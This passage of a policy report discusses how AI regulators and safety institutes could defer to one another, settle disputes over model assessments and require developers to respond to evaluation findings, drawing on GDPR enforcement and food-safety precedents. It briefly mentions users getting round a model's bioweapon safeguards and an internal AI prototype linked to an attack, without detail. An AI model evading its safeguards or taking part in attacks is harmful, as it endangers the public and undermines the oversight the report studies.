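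With the same deadlines, the effective standard depends on the legal arrangement. If both state laws apply, a developer that operates in both states has to report to New York within 72 hours. If each state accepted compliance with the other's law, the developer could take 15 days. Under preemption, federal law would override both state laws and the deadline would be whatever Congress chose, even 60 days.

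Preemption goes further than equivalence. It takes away a state's power to check whether a federal rule is strict enough and to change its mind later, both of which California can do under equivalence. The House text of the FRONTIER Act would even stop states from requiring developers to give assessors access to a model's weights or training data.

Supporters of preemption want to spare developers from following many inconsistent state laws. The White House also argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A single strong federal regulator could be better than several weak state ones, but Congress might remove the state rules without creating a strong regulator. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year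 ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Later proposals offer more federal oversight in exchange for preempting state law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would combine preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed passing the Great American AI Act as drafted but said a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

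AI institutes cooperate closely but seem not to have made any public commitment to accept one another's findings. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to share information and run joint tests, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Joint testing could turn into deference if one institute lost staff and began adding its name to the other's findings, but it isn't deference if both do part of the work and check the result.

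### Safeguards

A common minimum standard prevents a government from accepting approvals granted under a much weaker law. But the bank supervisors reached different results using the same rating system, so officials also need to check how well the other overseer applies the rules.

Federal agencies tried to do this when they set conditions for accepting state bank examinations. They considered the kind of reports a state produced, its budget, and whether it had accreditation from the state supervisors' own professional association. Those checks did not remove the gap in strictness. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that training and experience would have been better to check than budgets. For AI institutes, a record of finding planted flaws would be even more useful.

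An overseer that relies on another should also keep the right to reopen a case. EASA could ground the 737 MAX before the FAA did because it had kept that power. The right is useful only if the overseer learns of problems, and New York's rule on copies of federal reports helps with that. The overseer also needs enough skilled staff to act on what it learns, and years of deference can leave it without them. An expiry date on a preemption clause would at least force Congress to reconsider the clause.

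Re-examining a sample of the other overseer's approvals takes less work than repeating everything, but developers release too few models for this to catch mistakes quickly. Suppose a regulator examines 20 models a year, two of which are unacceptable, and misses one unacceptable model in five, so that it wrongly approves two models every five years. If a second regulator with the same accuracy and independent errors re-examined a random quarter of the approvals, it would catch a mistake only about once every 12 years. Repeating a random sample of the individual tests behind each approval would reveal careless work much sooner.

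Governments could also publish comparisons of how strict their overseers are. Comparing pass rates alone would be misleading, because one institute may receive safer models than another. The bank study avoided this problem because both supervisors rated the same banks. Governments could have two institutes separately assess the same few models each year, using the same question and threshold.

A public ranking of AI overseers would help governments decide whom to trust, but developers could also use it to find a lenient overseer. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions about which states to enter were related to how lenient the state supervisors were. Publishing a ranking would be safest where developers can't choose their overseer.

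### When deference is the better choice

Deference makes the most sense when one overseer has far better access than another. In the earlier example, deep access cut an assessor's miss rate from 50% to 20%, while its false alarm rate stayed at 10%. An institute with only basic access would therefore do better to accept the findings of one with deep access than to rely on its own tests alone.

It could instead add its own tests and block any model that fails either institute's tests. If their errors were independent, this would reduce misses from 20% to 10% but raise false alarms from 10% to 19%. The extra check may be worthwhile for the most serious risks. For lesser ones, the institute with basic access might do more good by examining a danger that nobody has tested for.

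Such differences in access already exist. A White House order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for some frontier developers to share models with the federal government for security testing before release. A small country without early access or classified information about threats would probably learn more from American findings than from a hurried test of its own. It would have more reason to be cautious about those findings if the American government wanted the developer to succeed, or shared its conclusion without the evidence.

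Overseers can also limit deference to cases where a mistake would do less damage. The Federal Reserve's rotation covered only banks with less than $10 billion in assets and one of the two best ratings. An AI regulator might accept another regulator's approval of a minor update but conduct its own examination of a much more capable model.

A regulator can also accept another's measurements without accepting its decision. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratories followed agreed methods. Each government still decides whether to allow a chemical. Under a similar agreement for AI, Canada would accept a British test showing that a model helps novices with dangerous biology, but would decide for itself how much help was too much. This would avoid most repeated testing without forcing every country to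 adopt the most lenient threshold.

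## Settling disputes and acting on findings

Overseers that judge independently will sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A decision rule can still produce an outcome, but the overseers need a dispute procedure to find out whether one of them made a mistake. The procedure works best if they agree on it before a dispute arises.

### Steps in a dispute procedure

Suppose a government institute finds that users can get around a model's safeguards against biological weapons, and a licensed verifier finds that they can't. They could settle this in five steps:

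1. They write down the exact claim they dispute, such as whether a skilled user can get past the safeguards within a day.
2. They exchange their evidence, including prompts, settings and raw results.
3. They repeat the disputed tests together, or a third party repeats them.
4. They publish what they still disagree about and why, leaving out dangerous details.
5. A named official decides what the developer must do, by a date set at the start.

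Writing down the claim may be enough to end the dispute, if the two bodies turn out to have tested different things.

Exchanging evidence is harder because much of it belongs to the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the developer and the body overseeing the verifiers receive the full report, including confidential material. A business that uses the model would learn only what concerns its own system. In a dispute, the other assessor would need the full report too.

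Before repeating a test, the two sides should agree on the method, the number of attempts and which results would change their minds. Suppose the institute got past the safeguards in 4 of 20 attempts and the verifier in 1 of 20. If they were equally good at it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. They should therefore make many more attempts before arguing about whose method is better.

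Few published results allow even a simple comparison between evaluators. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The developer and an outsider had both reported results for only 180 of nearly 50,000 pairings. In those cases, the developers' reports contained none of the basic details needed to reproduce the test, and the outsiders' reports contained about 17% of them. Unpublished re-tests may be more common.

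### What happens to the model in the meantime

As with missing findings, the default determines who benefits from delay. If the developer can release the model during a dispute, it can prolong the dispute by arguing over the wording of the claim and asking for another round of tests. If the model earns $20 million a week, stretching a dispute from 6 weeks to 26 brings in another $400 million, so a later fine of a few million would not deter the developer.

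If the developer has to hold the model back, an overseer with a weak case could block a release for months by never finishing its work.

The better default depends on how easily the developer could reverse a release. A company can withdraw online access to a model but can't recall downloaded weights, so there is a strong case for holding back downloadable weights while assessors dispute a catastrophic risk. Suspending a model that people already use also disrupts their work, so officials should have stronger evidence before ordering a suspension.

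Officials can often choose an option between full release and no release. The developer could block the disputed ability, or give access only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The interim rule should also cover use inside the company, since an internal prototype was behind the Hugging Face attack.

A regulator could make each side bear the consequences of its own delays. It might hold the model back for 45 days, the longest that a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last. Days when the developer was late with documents or access would not count toward the 45, and the hold would lapse if the objector missed its deadline. But an understaffed institute can be right even when it is slow, so an official should be able to extend the hold by giving written reasons based on the evidence so far.

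### How the EU settles disputes over data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most developed procedure for settling disputes between regulators. A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, usually in the country of its main EU base. For Meta and its messaging service WhatsApp, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

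The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can file objections, which must be relevant and reasoned. The lead can accept an objection or send the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. The board's decision binds all of them, including the lead.

The board needs fewer votes to reach a decision as time passes. It first has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, according to the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021), and its chair can add a second month for a complex case. If the board still hasn't decided, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority. In a board of 27 members, the number of votes needed would fall from 18 to 14, so a minority could not block a decision just by waiting.

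That decision concerned WhatsApp, which the DPC began investigating in December 2018 over whether it told people clearly enough what it did with their data. The DPC circulated a draft in December 2020 proposing a fine of €30–50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog (2021). Eight authorities objected, two of them German and the others from France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal. They challenged the size of the fine, the scope of the investigation and the DPC's view that some data about non-users was anonymous.

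The DPC suggested compromises in April 2021. Italy's authority withdrew one objection, but no compromise satisfied everyone, so the DPC rejected the remaining objections and referred them to the board in June. In July the board told the DPC to increase the fine, and the DPC then fined WhatsApp €225 million, 4.5 to 7.5 times what it had first proposed.

The DPC's own investigator had thought WhatsApp broke a rule on explaining the "legitimate interests" behind its use of data, but the DPC's decision-maker rejected that finding. The other authorities later raised the same point in their objections. AI assessors should likewise include their staff's dissenting views in the evidence they share, because these may show another overseer what to examine.

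In the Meta case, the DPC found that Facebook had unlawfully transferred European users' data to the United States. According to the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023* (2023), the dispute was partly over whether to add a fine and an order covering data already transferred. The board required both. Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations* reports that the board told the DPC to start calculating the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The fine was €1.2 billion, the largest ever under the GDPR.

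| | WhatsApp | Meta (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation began | December 2018 | 2020 |
| Fine in the Irish draft | €30–50 million | None |
| Board's decision | July 28, 2021 | April 13, 2023 |
| Final Irish decision | August 20, 2021 | May 12, 2023 |
| Fine imposed | €225 million | €1.2 billion |

The board can therefore overrule a lead authority that the others consider too lenient. The two cases don't show how lenient the DPC usually is, because cases reach the board only when another authority objects and the lead disagrees. A larger fine also doesn't prove that the board was right, since the board could have been too harsh.

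### Delays and court challenges

The board's decision was the quickest stage of the WhatsApp case. The DPC took two years to produce a draft. Objections and attempts at compromise took another five months, and the board then decided within eight weeks of the referral. Its deadlines could not speed up the earlier stages, because the other authorities had nothing to object to until the DPC produced its draft.

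A lead authority can also fail to produce a draft. The privacy group noyb complained in *Background On The DPC's Decision* that the DPC had split the case about Facebook's transfers into two procedures. The DPC sent other authorities a draft in the investigation it had opened itself, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, said his original complaint had waited nine years without one. Schrems was a party to the dispute, but the example shows why a deadline should start when a concern is raised rather than when the lead is ready.

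Delay can also change what a decision achieves. Meta's fine covered data transfers that had continued for almost three years, from July 2020 until the final decision. The decision also ordered Meta to suspend future transfers, but a new agreement between the EU and the United States eased that obligation, according to ISW Legal's *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers* (2023). Meta still faced the fine but avoided much of the disruption that an earlier order would have caused.

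WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in Ireland's courts and the board's decision in the EU's General Court. The General Court dismissed the second case in December 2022, ruling that the board's decision was only an intermediate step. In February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* that WhatsApp could challenge the board's decision directly, because the DPC could not change the board's conclusions. It sent the case back to the General Court.

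Four and a half years after WhatsApp was fined, the EU's courts had decided only whether they could hear the case and had yet to examine whether the company had broken the law. An AI law could avoid some of this delay by stating which decision a developer can challenge and in which court.

### The EU's new deadlines

The EU has since adopted a regulation to speed up these cases. CADE's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement* reports that the lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit a draft, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months. In complex cases, the lead must send the other authorities an early summary of the key issues, including the planned scope, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. In the WhatsApp case, this might have revealed the disagreement over scope before the DPC had spent two years on its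 draft.

A missed deadline does not invalidate the lead's later actions, but the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) adds a useful penalty for delay. If the lead extends its deadline, other authorities can warn it that people's rights need urgent protection. If the lead then misses the extended deadline, the law presumes that the case is urgent, which helps those authorities take temporary measures in their own countries and puts the lead's control of the case at risk.

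The time limits are still generous. The DPC's draft on WhatsApp, which took just over 24 months, would have met the 27-month limit for complex cases. According to Mondaq, the rules apply to cases opened after April 2, 2027, so the first 15-month deadlines will fall in mid-2028. EDRi's *A missed opportunity for enforcement* argues that the regulation does not address the political and structural causes of weak enforcement, and may make the authorities' work harder.

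Even 15 months would be far too long for a dispute about a frontier model. UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5 happened in July 2026, and by October the institute was already comparing that model with its successors.

### A duty to explain scientific disagreements

EU food law addresses a different problem: officials may receive conflicting scientific advice without knowing why it conflicts. EFSA, the food safety authority that disagreed with IARC over glyphosate, must by law watch for such conflicts. If it substantively disagrees with another EU agency, the two must either resolve the disagreement or give the European Commission a joint document explaining the disputed scientific issues and the uncertainties in the data. They must also publish the document.

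EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had to do this for bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and the linings of food cans. In April 2023, EFSA cut its daily intake limit by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. The two agencies had met in November 2022 to discuss their differences. EMA said they could not reach agreement, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

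EFSA and EMA disagreed about what counts as harm. EFSA based its limit on a change in white blood cells, which it considered an early sign of harm. EMA wanted stronger evidence that the change leads to disease in people, and also questioned how EFSA had applied results from animals to humans. The British government's Committee on Toxicity describes the disagreement as partly a choice between an "intermediate" effect and the final, observable one.

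EFSA estimated that people's intake was roughly 100 to 1,000 times its new limit, Chemistry World reports. Germany's risk assessment institute had proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, according to BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023). The intake that EFSA considered far too high would therefore have been at or below the German limit.

According to the joint document, which did not resolve the dispute, collecting more data on people's intake would not resolve it either. The Commission had to decide whether an early sign of harm was enough to justify action, and in December 2024 it banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

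AI assessors could have the same kind of disagreement. One may treat a high score on a virology test as an early sign of danger, while another wants evidence that the model helps novices do real laboratory work. A joint document would let officials see the difference without working it out from two long reports.

The duty to write a joint report had no deadline when EFSA and EMA acted under it. *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related to 2023/0455(COD)*, a set of proposals by a member of the European Parliament, suggested a deadline of six months. AI regulators would probably need a deadline closer to six weeks.

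### Which steps exist for AI

Current AI arrangements contain several parts of a dispute procedure, but none contains all of them.

| | Voluntary evaluations | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing evidence | If the developer agrees | Officials and the developer get the IVO's full report; the auditor can read it | The developer gives available reports to the AI Office |
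| Repeating tests | If the developer agrees | The Under Secretary can order it | The AI Office can test the model or appoint experts |
| Explaining the disagreement in public | Within the limits of the contract | Redacted reports, but no joint explanation | No joint explanation required |
| Who decides | The developer | Nobody for ordinary disputes; the Commerce Secretary in emergencies | The Commission |
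| Deadline for settling a dispute | None | None, though reports and replies have deadlines | None fixed |
| The model in the meantime | The developer decides | Stays in use unless the Secretary intervenes | Stays in use unless the Commission intervenes |

UK AISI and Anthropic came closest to a full procedure after the July incident, because they shared evidence and published their disagreement, and AISI asked METR for an outside review. But they did this voluntarily, and nobody was responsible for deciding what should happen if they still disagreed.

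Whether findings are published also depends heavily on the contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report and let METR publish without their approval. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, and warns that an "exit clause" can let a developer stop the publication of unfavourable findings altogether. Such a clause may persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it also lets the company keep a dispute from the public.

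The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and did not make clear who had the authority to decide. Without a threshold, it can be unclear whether a finding requires a response.

### Whether developers act on findings

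Settling disputes achieves little if developers ignore undisputed findings. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports on frontier models, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded.

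The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, most of which called for no response. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning that a test or other observation had revealed a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. They judged which hazards were credible using developers' own safety frameworks, so a company could not easily dismiss these findings as outside its concerns. Of the 211, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

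For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to state publicly that it took the measure in response to the finding.

Suppose an institute reports that a certain trick gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. The developer's response counts if it adds a filter and credits the institute's report. Adding the filter without crediting the report doesn't count, whether or not the developer announces it, and neither does thanking the institute and promising to study the problem.

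The 86% may therefore include problems that companies fixed without announcing it. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share left unfixed would be 43%. Companies can have good reasons for fixing a problem quietly, since a detailed announcement might help attackers or be used against the company in court. They had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

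The sample also consists only of reports that outsiders published, so it leaves out problems that assessors reported privately. Developers may respond more often to an assessor they invited. OpenAI, for example, adopted some of the recommendations on gpt-oss and explained why it rejected others. But developers may also be more willing to ignore a warning that the public never sees.

Secret fixes still make oversight harder. Other assessors can't check whether an undisclosed fix works, and a regulator can't distinguish assessors whose warnings lead to improvements from those whose warnings are useless. A later assessor may waste weeks looking for a problem the developer has already fixed.

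Governments also responded to few findings. The researchers found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but binding action in only one case. This is partly because governments lacked legal powers, since California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. Many of the findings may not have justified binding action. Even so, developers had little reason to expect a public finding to bring legal consequences.

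The companies' frameworks did little to oblige them to respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. Several companies have published fuller frameworks since then.

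### Requiring an answer

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes could make AI developers respond more consistently. American transport safety has a simple rule of this kind. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it.

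The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to answer recommendations, but only those from the IVO they had hired. If a university or a foreign institute found the same problem, the developer would not have to reply.

A regulator could extend the duty to significant findings from any assessor it recognises. The developer would have to describe its fix, say when it would have one, or explain why it disagreed. The assessor could then re-test the model and record whether the problem remained. The regulator would see the details, while the public might see only whether a finding was open, fixed or disputed.

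The 179 significant findings came to only about four a month across the whole industry, so replying to them might create less paperwork than developers fear, although a duty to reply would probably encourage assessors to report more. A developer that disputed a finding would have to identify the claim it rejected, which is also the first step in a dispute procedure.
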